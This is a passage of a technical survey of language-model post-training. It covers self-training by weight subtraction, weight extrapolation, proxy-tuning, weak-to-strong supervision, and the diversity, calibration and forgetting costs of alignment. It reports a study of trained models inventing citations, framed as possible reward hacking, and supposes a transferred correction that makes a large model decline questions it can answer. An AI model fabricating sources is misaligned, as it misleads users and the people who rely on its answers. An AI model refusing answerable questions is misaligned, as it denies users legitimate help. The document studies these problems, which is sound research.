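This works because image generators usually favor probable outputs when they sample. Suppose 60% of real photographs of an animal show it from the front, but a model gives front views a probability of 70%, and sampling raises their share of its images to 80%. A little training on those images moves the model's probability from 70% to 74%. Starting again from 70% and moving w times as far in the opposite direction, measured in log-odds, gives 66% at w = 1 and 61% at w = 2, which is close to the true 60%. At w = 4 the 51% result is too low.

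But if the model had started at 55%, below the true figure, the same reversal would have made it worse. The method works only if self-training exaggerates the model's existing error. Alemohammad and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions, this is true when the model is close to a good one and the sampler favors probable outputs. If the sampler favors improbable outputs, self-training improves the model and Neon makes it worse, but they say such samplers are rare in practice.

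On ImageNet, Neon improved one strong model's FID, the image-quality score from the autoguidance tests, from 1.28 to 1.02. The extra training used 0.36% as much computation as the original training. In other tests, 1,000 generated images were enough to improve the results. The gain comes from variety, because the images cover more of the range of real photographs as w grows. A smaller share of them look realistic, though, and past some point that loss outweighs the gain.

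An earlier method, SIMS, subtracts predictions instead of weights. In *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data*, Alemohammad, Humayun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an image model on 1.5 million of its own images, which worsened its FID from 2.56 to 6.07. They kept both models and subtracted the worse one's predictions at every sampling step, as autoguidance does, which improved the FID to 1.73. With a suitable subtraction strength, they repeated the process for 100 generations without the model deteriorating. Autoguidance took a model with the same starting score to 1.34 using a small, undertrained guide, so a self-trained copy is not necessarily the best bad model. However, a developer can make a self-trained copy from the finished model alone. A newer variant, *A Frozen Pixel-Space Diffusion Model Can Guide Itself with Its Own Samples* (2026), avoids the second model by training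 a small adapter inside the first.

In September 2026, Batsell, Walker and Baraniuk (2026), in *Improving Generative Model Self-Training with Geometrically Modified Outputs*, improved both methods by making the bad examples worse. Their generators turn random numbers into an image in one step. For each image, they find the combination of random numbers that affects it most, and exaggerate its influence at the expense of all the others. Training on the exaggerated images strengthens the fault that subtraction then removes. These are the FID scores:

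| Image model | Original | Neon | Neon with exaggerated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMM | 8.34 | 7.32 | 6.25 |
| MeanFlow, smaller | 6.08 | 5.70 | 5.60 |
| MeanFlow, larger | 3.97 | 3.74 | 3.70 |
| AlphaFlow, smaller | 5.55 | 5.36 | 5.16 |
| AlphaFlow, larger | 2.93 | 2.64 | 2.59 |

The extra gain is large for IMM and tiny for the larger MeanFlow model. On IMM, exaggerated images also nearly doubled the gain from SIMS-style subtraction, from 0.75 to 1.42. In a test on the smaller MeanFlow model, adding random noise of the same size to the images did not work as well, so the kind of change matters.

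All of these results come from images, where success means matching real photographs. Language models also tend to favor probable outputs when they sample, so Neon could in principle restore variety to their text. It is less clear whether that would improve an assistant, because its developers want answers that are better than typical text, and some outputs are rare because training suppressed them for good reason.

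### Extrapolating the weights, then contrasting the predictions

In *EpiCoDe*, Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025) combine the two kinds of subtraction to improve a model fine-tuned on a small dataset. They save the model after one pass through the data and again after two. They extrapolate from the first checkpoint through the second to get a third model, then use contrastive decoding to subtract the second model's predictions from the third's.

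They tested four models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights on Chinese law questions, grade-school math and logic puzzles, and repeated each experiment ten times. The table averages the three subjects:

| Model | Fine-tuned | Extrapolation only | Contrastive decoding only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.8% | 50.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 52.2% | 53.1% | 52.6% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 64.3% | 65.0% | 65.3% | 65.7% |
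| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.7% | 55.8% | 57.7% | 58.5% |

The gains are modest, but the combination beat ordinary fine-tuning in 117 of 120 runs. Subtracting the predictions of the first-pass checkpoint usually added little to extrapolation, but subtracting those of the model from before fine-tuning often gave worse results than not intervening. Tao and colleagues explain this by saying that subtraction needs compatible errors, as in autoguidance, and that the two closest models share the most errors.

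The gain from combining the methods is a little surprising. Let D be the difference in logits between the second checkpoint and the first. If logits changed in proportion to weights, extrapolating by μ would add μD, and contrastive decoding of strength λ would add another λμD. Extrapolation alone would give the same total, μ(1 + λ)D, with a larger μ. Tao and colleagues had already tuned their settings on held-out questions, so the extra 0.3 to 0.8 points over the better single method must come from somewhere else. The cutoff in contrastive decoding and the second tunable setting may contribute, but the most likely reason is that logits change only approximately in proportion to weights.

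### When arithmetic on weights is a fair approximation

A network multiplies its weights together across layers, so its output can't be exactly proportional to them. Suppose a model has only two weights, and its output is their product. Fine-tuning moves both weights from 1 to 1.1, which raises the output from 1 to 1.21. Extrapolating with α = 1 moves both weights to 1.2 and the output to 1.44, close to the 1.42 expected if the output changed in proportion to the weights. At α = 10, the weights are 2.1 and the output is 4.41, far above the expected 3.31.

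The size of the whole step, α times the change, therefore matters, not α itself. ExPO could use α = 25 on the model trained with 5% of the data because that model's weights had barely changed. Fierro and Roger offer the same intuition for weight steering, that fine-tuning changes weights so little that its effects are roughly linear. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* makes part of this precise by proving that, under certain conditions, changing weights and shifting activations are equivalent to first order. This helps explain why Perin and colleagues could turn a steering vector into a weight edit. The equivalence is only first-order, however, and their edit controlled traits while reducing MMLU accuracy less than activation steering did at the same layer.

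The approximation also gets worse as edits accumulate. Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors for different tasks are usually almost perpendicular, which limits interference between them. Adding two image-recognition vectors to one model preserved 98.9% of the accuracy of separate specialized models, but adding all eight preserved 91.2%. In Perin and colleagues' tests on Llama, subtracting any one of three ordinary task vectors left the math score at about 76%, but subtracting all three cut it to 33%. If the vectors share a component that the model needs, as *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* found, subtracting three of them removes that component three times.

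Arithmetic on weights fails when the models don't share a history. When Zheng and colleagues tried to extrapolate between two chat models built on different base models, the resulting model collapsed. Extrapolating between two chat models trained separately from the same base didn't cause a collapse, but it didn't improve them either, even though one was better than the other. Quality may peak somewhere on the straight line between two such models and already be falling by the time the line reaches the better one.

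Even when two checkpoints share a history, extrapolating from them doesn't improve the model if quality wasn't rising when training stopped. Extrapolating from the Mistral 7B base model through its SFT version made the answers worse. Zheng and colleagues argue that this happened because SFT, unlike preference training, does not steadily improve a model as judged by human preferences.

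## Carrying a small model's before-and-after difference to a larger model

If a 7B model and a 70B model use the same vocabulary, a developer can measure how training changed the small model's prediction for each token and apply that change to the large model's predictions. The developer works with predictions because the small model's weight changes cannot be added to the large model. This method takes much less compute than training the large model the same way.

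### Learning from a weak supervisor

People may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a version of this problem with a small model in the place of the person. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels for a task, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a large model on those labels, mistakes included. They then measured the share of the performance gap recovered:

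> (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the large model's score after fine-tuning on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. GPT-4 typically recovered half the gap on standard language tasks when supervised by a GPT-2-level model. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

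The wrong labels aren't marked, so a student that fitted the labels perfectly would copy every mistake and recover none of the gap. The students avoided this partly because they trained briefly on limited data. They still agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have learned some of the mistakes. On the chatbot task, when the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion through theoretical analysis and advises against training too long on weak labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that a gap between such students and models trained on correct labels has persisted in later work.

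Using the difference between two weak models may avoid part of this problem. Suppose a small base model's logit for some token is too high by *e*, and is still too high by *e* after alignment (the training that turns it into an assistant). A larger model trained to imitate the aligned model would learn this error, but subtracting the earlier logit from the later one removes it. If alignment also made a useful change *d* and introduced a new error *f*, the difference is *d* + *f*, which still includes the new error.

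### Adding the change to a large model's predictions

Two groups applied this to language models at about the same time. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, call the method emulated fine-tuning, and Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, call it proxy-tuning. At each token, both use the rule

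> log π_new = log π_large base + log π_small aligned − log π_small base + constant

where the constant makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the rule with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The probabilities in this version are invented:

| Next token | Small base | Small aligned | Ratio | Large base | Large base × ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
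| Paris | 0.20 | 0.38 | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.665 | 0.81 |
| Boston | 0.30 | 0.57 | 1.9 | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.12 |
| 1955 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.060 | 0.07 |

The large base model ranks Paris above the wrong city, but its most likely continuation is the year. Both small models rank the wrong city above Paris. Alignment made the small model more likely to answer with a place, raising both cities' probabilities by the same factor, so the small models' error about the city cancels out of the before-and-after difference. Adding that difference to the large model makes "Paris" the most likely answer, though none of the three models ranks it first.

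Running three models for every token is slow. Mitchell and colleagues made generation nearly 2.5 times as fast, without changing the output, by using the small aligned model to draft several tokens at a time and the other models to check them.

### What transferred and what did not

If the correction came from the large model's own base and aligned versions, the rule would return the large aligned model exactly. Any difference between the rule's output and that model therefore measures how far the small model's correction differs from the large model's.

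Mitchell and colleagues made this comparison in three model families, with GPT-4 as the judge. On a scale where the small aligned model scores 0 and the large aligned model scores 1, the combination scored nearly 0.7 for factual accuracy. It gained less in helpfulness. The reverse combination, which applies a large model's correction to a small base model, gained more in helpfulness than in accuracy. Factual accuracy seems to depend mostly on the size of the base model, while helpfulness seems to depend partly on aligning a large model. The accuracy scores are somewhat uncertain, since human raters and GPT-4 agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained an error. When the researchers checked 30 of the disagreements, they sided with GPT-4 in 77%.

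Liu and colleagues used the 7B Llama 2 models to correct the 70B base model:

| Test | 70B base | 7B chat | 70B base, corrected | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (win rate) | 3.7% | 82.5% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Grade-school math | 9.6% | 23.0% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| Toxic continuations (lower is better) | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3% | 55.9% | 59.2% | 68.3% |
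| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 53.9% | 81.3% | 85.1% | 79.6% |

They report that the correction closes 88% of the gap between the 70B base and chat models. That figure overstates the correction's benefit, because the base model struggles to address the question and the 7B chat model closes much of the gap alone. If the gap is instead measured between the 7B and 70B chat models, as in OpenAI's experiments, the correction closes 70% of it on instructions, 31% on math and 27% on multiple-choice truthfulness.

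The corrected model answered open-ended questions more truthfully than the 70B chat model (92.3% against 85.8%). Liu and colleagues suggest that leaving the large model's weights unchanged preserves knowledge that fine-tuning can damage. In the 13B model, the tokens whose probability rose most on these questions came from phrases such as "is a common myth" and "There is no scientific". In math, the correction affected the setup of a calculation more than its result. Both patterns fit the view that alignment mainly changes style and reasoning.

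Programming skill transferred poorly. A 70B model corrected by a 7B coding model solved 70.7% of problems on one test and 50.6% on another. The 7B coding model alone solved 68.9% and 53.6%, and a 70B model trained directly on code solved 89.2% and 67.6%. The reason may be that the rule is equivalent to adding the difference between the large and small base models to the small coding model, and Liu and colleagues suspect that more general pretraining adds little to a model already specialized in code.

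### Training the correction into the large model

Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, avoid running three models by training the large one to reproduce the correction. Their method, WSPO, takes a set of prompts and answers and minimizes

> (1/length) · [γ · log(π/π₀) − log(π_small aligned/π_small before)]²

where π is the large model in training and π₀ is its frozen starting point. The answers need no labels, because they only supply text on which to compare the two log-ratios. Even answers that a preference dataset marks as rejected worked. At γ = 1, the large model learns to change each answer's probability by the same factor as the small model did. At γ = 0.5, the target log-ratio doubles, so a factor of 3 becomes a factor of 9.

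Zhu and colleagues first applied DPO to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which raised its win rate on Arena-Hard from 2.4% to 4.0%. Transferring the small model's before-and-after difference to Qwen2-7B-Instruct raised the larger model's win rate from 39.7% to 49.6%, while ordinary DPO on the 7B model left it at 39.3%. Accuracy on general knowledge and grade-school math barely changed.

The WSPO paper doesn't explain why such a small improvement grew so much. WSPO may simply have moved the large model further in a useful direction than DPO did. A separate dialogue test used γ = 0.1, which makes the target ten times the small model's own log-ratio. Such amplification would make the gain partly extrapolation.

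The full difference between a base model and a finished assistant transferred much less well. Zhu and colleagues used the difference between Qwen2-1.5B and its Instruct version to train the 7B base model, whose Arena-Hard score rose only from 7.7% to 9.3%. They take this as a sign that the large model first needs good SFT data of its own.

Feng and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that transferring a difference can succeed where imitation fails. Reinforcement learning had raised a 1.5B model's score on AIME 2024 from 28.5% to 51.3%. A 7B model that already scored 56.7% fell to about 50% when it was trained to imitate the improved small model, but rose to 63.1% when it was trained on the change that reinforcement learning had produced in the small model.

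In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the proxy-tuning rule to construct a teacher, then train an 8B model to match the teacher's predictions on the 8B model's own answers. When the correction was the difference between a 4B model's predictions before and after reinforcement learning on math, the 8B model's average math score rose from 17.0% to 51.8%. Training the 8B model to imitate the improved 4B model instead gave 46.5%. The improved 4B model itself scored 48.8%, so it was smaller than the 8B model but already better at math. In a stricter test, the correction came from two ordinary base models, a 4B and a 0.6B, that both scored below the 8B model, and it still raised the 8B model's math score to 23.0%.

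### Passing the difference on as text

Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, use the small pair to write training examples. Their method, ConG, has four steps:

1. Align a small model with DPO and keep the version from before.
2. Answer a set of prompts by contrastive decoding between the two versions.
3. Fine-tune the large model to imitate those answers.
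4. Have the fine-tuned large model answer the same prompts, then train it with DPO to prefer the contrastive answers to its own.

In step 2, the score of each token that passes the usual cutoff is

> (1 − α) · log(π_after/π_before) + α · log π_after

Setting α to 1 gives ordinary decoding, and setting it to 0 uses only the log-ratio. Jiang and colleagues used 0.4 for Llama and 0.5 for Qwen.

Apart from the constant β, the log-ratio is the token's share of the implicit reward, so they argue that contrastive decoding approximately maximizes implicit reward. They called this an equivalence in an earlier version of the paper (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), but in the published version they call it a correlation, which is more accurate. Their program always picks the highest-scoring token, so at any point in the text, lowering α can't lower the log-ratio of the token it picks. But, as with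 token-by-token extrapolation, picking the highest-scoring token at every step need not produce the best answer.

Their proof for random sampling also wrongly replaces π_after raised to the power α with π_after. Suppose alignment changes the probabilities of two tokens from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.1. The average log-ratio is then 0.23 under ordinary sampling but only 0.15 at α = 0, the opposite of what the proof claims.

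The experiments used 3B models to train larger ones. The scores average four win rates from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard:

| Training of the large model | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| SFT on the small model's answers from before alignment | 23.4 | 14.1 |
| SFT on the small model's answers from after alignment | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| WSPO | 25.6 | 18.1 |
| WeakTeacher, the strongest earlier method tested | 43.5 | 32.6 |
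| SFT on contrastive answers (steps 1 to 3) | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| ConG (all four steps) | 52.7 | 41.6 |

The most informative comparison is between the third and sixth rows. In both, the large model learns to imitate an aligned small model, and using contrastive answers adds 12.1 points for Qwen and 9.5 for Llama. The low WSPO scores are weaker evidence about that method, because Jiang and colleagues ran it on the small model's own answers instead of outside ones, which they acknowledge reduces its performance.

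The small models were not really weak on these tests. After DPO, the 3B Qwen model averaged 37.8, more than the untrained 7B model's 35.2. The information about which answers were better came originally from an 8B reward model, which ranked the answers used to align the 3B model. On AlpacaEval 2, ConG raised Qwen's win rate by 21.7 points, but by only 10.7 after correcting for length, so some of the gain reflects the length of the answers.

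The methods ranked in the same order when GPT-5 was the judge. ConG also worked about as well across model families, scoring 51.7 when a Llama model taught the Qwen one. The two models don't need the same vocabulary because the method passes text between them. Gains were larger when the small and large models were closer in size.

### Whether one correction fits every size

All these methods assume that a large model needs roughly the same correction as a small one. The shortfalls in math, code and helpfulness show that it often needs a different or stronger correction.

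Even the right strength is hard to determine. The small pair's log-ratio reflects the reward divided by β, and Feng and colleagues point out that the two checkpoints alone aren't enough to recover either β or the reward's scale. They therefore adjust the large model's KL penalty during training, raising it by 1% when the small pair's change on average favors the large model's candidate tokens and lowering it by 1% when the change disfavors them.

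The method can transfer harmful changes as easily as helpful ones, and errors that alignment introduces in the small model can outweigh the large model's knowledge. In the Yo-Yo Ma example, suppose alignment had also raised the small model's probability for the wrong answer, Boston, to 0.90 and left 0.05 each for Paris and 1955. The ratios would then be 3 for Boston, 0.25 for Paris and 0.1 for 1955. The combined model would give Boston 50% and Paris 29%, although the large base model gave Paris seven times the probability of Boston.

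A correction that suits the small model can be wrong for a larger one that knows more. Suppose a small model can answer 70% of a set of questions, and alignment raises the share it declines from 10% to the appropriate 30%. That multiplies the odds of declining by about 3.9. The same correction would make a large model that declines 5% of the questions decline 17%, even though it can answer nearly all of them. Liu and colleagues saw a possible sign of this when they varied the correction's strength. Truthfulness kept rising as the correction got stronger, but answers were most informative at 0.4 times the normal strength, perhaps because stronger corrections made the model decline more often.

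The choice of small model also matters. *To Intervene or Not* (2026) tested a related approach, in which one model suggests tokens to another, on nine models from three families. When a Qwen model made the suggestions, the approach failed on all six benchmarks if the other model was also a Qwen, and had mixed results if it came from a different family. One model's guidance therefore may not suit another, even within the same family.

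One remedy is to fit the correction to the large model. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) adds a small reasoning model's before-and-after difference to a large model that doesn't reason at length. Because long and short reasoning produce very different predictions, the researchers also train the small model with DPO on answers from both models, to teach it to correct the large model's mistakes without undoing its strengths.

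## Abilities and variety lost in moving away from the base

A base model follows instructions worse than the assistant trained from it, but its answers vary more, its confidence often matches its accuracy more closely, and it may have skills that later training weakens. A method that moves a model away from its base also risks losing these advantages.

### Variety and randomness

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the Llama 3.1 base model with three successive checkpoints of the Tülu 3 recipe and with Meta's chat version. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base model gave fairly evenly spread answers. The other four models strongly favored 7, and Meta's chat version chose it most of the time.

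Predictability is costly in games like rock-paper-scissors. West and Potts had the models play against a program that could see their probabilities and pick the best reply. In their version of hide-and-seek, the program searched the likeliest hiding place. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for the 70B models:

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
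| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3, final | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's chat model | −50.1 | −38.0 |

West and Potts also held four small poetry contests with human judges. The base model wrote the most original poem in all four, but never the most pleasant. The judges' overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but not with originality (−0.08), so training on such preferences would reward pleasant poems.

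To find where variety disappears, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. They measured how much the answers differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. These are the changes at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety:

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
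|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct go through the same three kinds of training, so the method alone does not determine at which stage variety falls. Karouzos and colleagues point to the training data, since Think's SFT answers came from just two teacher models. RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety but improved less, solving 49% to 61% of grade-school math problems on one try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

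Some of the lost variety was only in wrong answers, so Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers alone. On IFEval, the test of precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, but on a set of short programming problems only 38% did. Stories have no correct answer to filter by. Think and Instruct lost 63% of the base model's variety on stories, but a judge model preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

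Turning off Think's reasoning did not bring the variety back, but further training recovered some. Instruct's SFT stage, which starts from Think's SFT checkpoint and uses data from more sources, recovered a median of 40% of what Think had lost. However, that may be new variety learned from the new data rather than the base model's own.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Its confidence can be stated in words or inferred, for example from how often repeated answers agree. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measures confidence as the share of sampled answers with the same meaning, and reports that base models are remarkably well calibrated on factual questions by this measure. Instruction training with reinforcement learning systematically broke this calibration, as did reasoning at length before answering.

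Rewarding correct answers encourages overconfidence. Suppose a model cannot tell apart a group of questions on which answer A is right 70% of the time and B is right 30% of the time. If it answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, its samples reflect its uncertainty, and it is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If it always answers A, it is right 70% of the time, so the reward favors this policy, but its samples no longer show any uncertainty. A KL anchor to the first policy at β = 0.05 would hardly help, because the optimal policy would still answer A more than 99.9% of the time.

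*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data with SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.034 after SFT and 0.135 after reinforcement learning. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 88% of the time after SFT, 81% after reinforcement learning and 79% after DPO. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been through reinforcement learning, so SFT can evidently repair calibration afterward.

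More reinforcement learning may not repair the loss, because it can only reinforce what the model already produces. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), the base models' sampled answers did not cover a range of confidence levels, so there were no well-calibrated answers to reinforce. Similarly, in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models sampled few distinct values when stating their confidence during standard training. That training narrowed the average gap between confidence and accuracy, but made confidence a worse guide to which answers were right. SFT on calibration beforehand doubled the number of distinct values sampled and improved both measures.

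However, SFT does not guarantee good calibration. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) tested a 7B model trained to imitate a stronger model's long reasoning. The model scored 0.526 at judging a problem's difficulty before solving it, where guessing scores 0.5.

### Invented citations

Made-up sources look like a clear case in which the base model is more honest. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) reports a study with preregistered hypotheses and analysis. Twelve checkpoints from three model families each answered 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine, under four prompts. Some questions had well-known sources, some had obscure ones and some had none. The study counted an answer as fabricated if it contained at least one invented citation, and as honest if it contained no citations.

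On questions with obscure sources, the estimated rate of fabricated answers rose from 4.8% for the base models to 56.7% for the final ones. But the base models rarely cited anything:

| Stage | Tülu 3 8B, answers with a citation | Tülu 3 70B | OLMo 2 13B | Odds of a fabricated answer, relative to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 21% | 19% | 5% | 1 |
| SFT | 62% | 67% | 55% | 10.0 |
| DPO | 80% | 84% | 76% | 17.1 |
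| Final | 80% | 84% | 76% | 17.0 |

Most of the increase therefore came with SFT, as the models learned to supply citations. The rate at the base checkpoint is low partly because the models failed to do what the prompt asked, as Naboulsi notes, so it does not show that base models are more careful.

The rate also depended heavily on the prompt. In trained models, asking for at least two citations raised it from 34% to 74%, while asking for a long answer without mentioning sources raised it only to about 45%. In the base models, asking for citations lowered the rate from 9% to under 1%. This drop does not hold for all base models. When Naboulsi added three more checkpoints, asking for citations raised the Qwen2.5-72B base model's rate from 48% to 72%.

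Contrary to Naboulsi's prediction, training did not raise fabrication most on questions with obscure sources, where the pressure to invent one is greatest, in either the 12-model or the 15-model analysis. A simple scoring model that saw only surface features of the citations preferred the trained models' answers 86% of the time, mostly because they cited more. A judge that did not check the citations could therefore reward invented sources, but the study did not vary the reward during training, and instruction-following alone could explain the results.

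### Older skills and distance from the starting model

Training on new material can erase old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on math, science questions or tool use. They trained some copies with SFT and others with reinforcement learning that rewarded success and had no KL penalty. At similar scores on the new task, the reinforcement learning copies kept nearly all their old skills, including general knowledge and coding, while the SFT copies lost much more.

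The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured only on prompts from the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues also taught a small network to recognize digits and clothing, then trained it further only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

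Because the new task has many correct solutions, training can end near the starting model or far from it. Suppose the network labels a picture of a 4 as "4" with probability 0.6, as "8" with probability 0.2, and as an odd digit otherwise. Reinforcement learning removes the odd labels and keeps the other two in proportion, at 0.75 and 0.25, for a KL divergence from the starting model of 0.22. SFT on data that labels every such picture "8" also reaches perfect accuracy, but its divergence is 1.61. Under some simplifying assumptions, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the correct solution closest to the starting model, among those the model can represent.

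Two experiments support this account. Shenfeld and colleagues identified the correct labels that would keep the small network closest to its starting point. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the algorithm itself did not protect old skills. They also tested whether reinforcement learning forgets less because it learns from wrong answers. A version that learned only from the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well, whereas SimPO, trained on right and wrong answers from outside sources, forgot about as much as SFT. The difference therefore came from training on the model's own answers.

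Later evidence is mixed. *GFT* (2026) reports the same pattern in a math model, with the largest divergence and the most forgetting after SFT. But in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), reinforcement learning preserved old skills better than SFT despite a larger KL divergence. SFT appeared to overwrite parts of the network used for the old task. This suggests that a model's outputs can change a lot while the parts of the network that support an old skill stay intact.

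Reinforcement learning can also cause substantial forgetting. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same math problems. Both improved at math, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions. SFT on a larger Qwen model's answers made Gemma worse on every task outside math, while Qwen improved on some. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the answers suited Qwen better because they came from a model in its own family.

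### A penalty that protects what the old model could do

The usual KL penalty is the reverse KL from the policy to the reference model. It averages over the policy's own answers, so it stays modest even when the policy stops giving a whole class of answers. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by two methods, each half the time. If one method succeeds 90% of the time and the other 70%, the optimal policy with a penalty weight of β = 0.05 uses the better method 98% of the time.

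Noise in training can lead a policy to favor one of two equally good methods. Once the policy has nearly stopped using the other, its samples rarely include that method, so a KL penalty estimated from them does little to bring it back. The pressure to narrow still comes from the reward, as *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. The KL penalty works against that pressure, but not always strongly enough.

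A forward KL penalty averages over the reference model's answers instead, so it becomes infinite if the policy drops a method altogether. Li, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, use it in a method called DPH-RL:

1. The starting model answers each training problem eight times.
2. Problems it nearly always solves go into one set, and the rest go into another.
3. On the hard set, the model trains for reward with no KL penalty.
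4. On the easy set, it trains only to keep the probability of its own earlier correct answers high.

Step 4 is in effect SFT on the model's old answers, a form of rehearsal. All SFT minimizes a forward KL divergence, measured from the distribution of whatever data it trains on. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes a simple model in which SFT on new data alone eventually erases the old behavior. If old data is mixed in, the model retains the old behavior in proportion to the old data's share of the mix.

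Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries, using problems from a collection called Bird. They tested it on Bird, on a second collection called Spider, and on math, which it had not trained on:

| Training | Bird, one try | Bird, 16 tries | Spider, 16 tries | Math, 8 to 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| No penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
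| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL (DPH-RL) | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

The forward penalty helped most on datasets other than Bird, which was used for training. On Bird, the reverse penalty preserved success over 16 tries just as well, and neither penalty matched the untrained model. DPH-RL also stops training for reward on problems the model has already mastered, so the direction of the penalty may not explain the whole benefit.

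### Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability

Researchers who disagree about what reinforcement learning does also measure success within many tries, using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. According to Cheng and colleagues, Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning raised pass@1, but that the base model often solved more problems when k was large. Yue and colleagues inferred that training mostly makes the model better at reaching solutions it could already find.

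Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@100. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 5% of attempts, and training raises its success rate to 90% on the first but lowers it to zero on the second. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, while average pass@100 falls from 99% to 50%.

Newer results support the original finding in some settings. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 grade-school math problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterward. The base model solved all 29 within 64 tries. But it solved them 23.5% of the time on a single random try, so they were not hard problems for it.

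Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled what a 1.5B model had learned before reinforcement learning. They created arithmetic puzzles that the model could solve by working forward from the start or backward from the result, with each direction suiting half the puzzles. After SFT on one direction, reinforcement learning on longer puzzles stalled at an accuracy of about 50% to 60%. After SFT on both, accuracy rose to at least 95%, mainly because the model learned which direction to use. The model also became more accurate when using a given method, but the researchers saw no new methods emerge.

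Cheng and colleagues reported in October 2026 that both sides can be right. In their experiments, pass@1 usually rose while pass@1024 fell, especially in math. But on a planning task called BoxNet, training Qwen3-14B on math raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Large gains tended to appear where the base model rarely succeeded.

Even a higher pass@1024 need not mean a new ability. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the chance of solving it within 1,024 tries rises from 10% to 64%. Cheng and colleagues also found that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 samples for the same problem. Sixteen samples are too few to show that a method is new. If the base model uses a method 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that none of the 16 samples will include it.

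Reinforcement learning alone has trouble extending a model's abilities beyond those of the base model, because the model gets no reward to learn from on problems it never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this point and argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can overcome the limitation.

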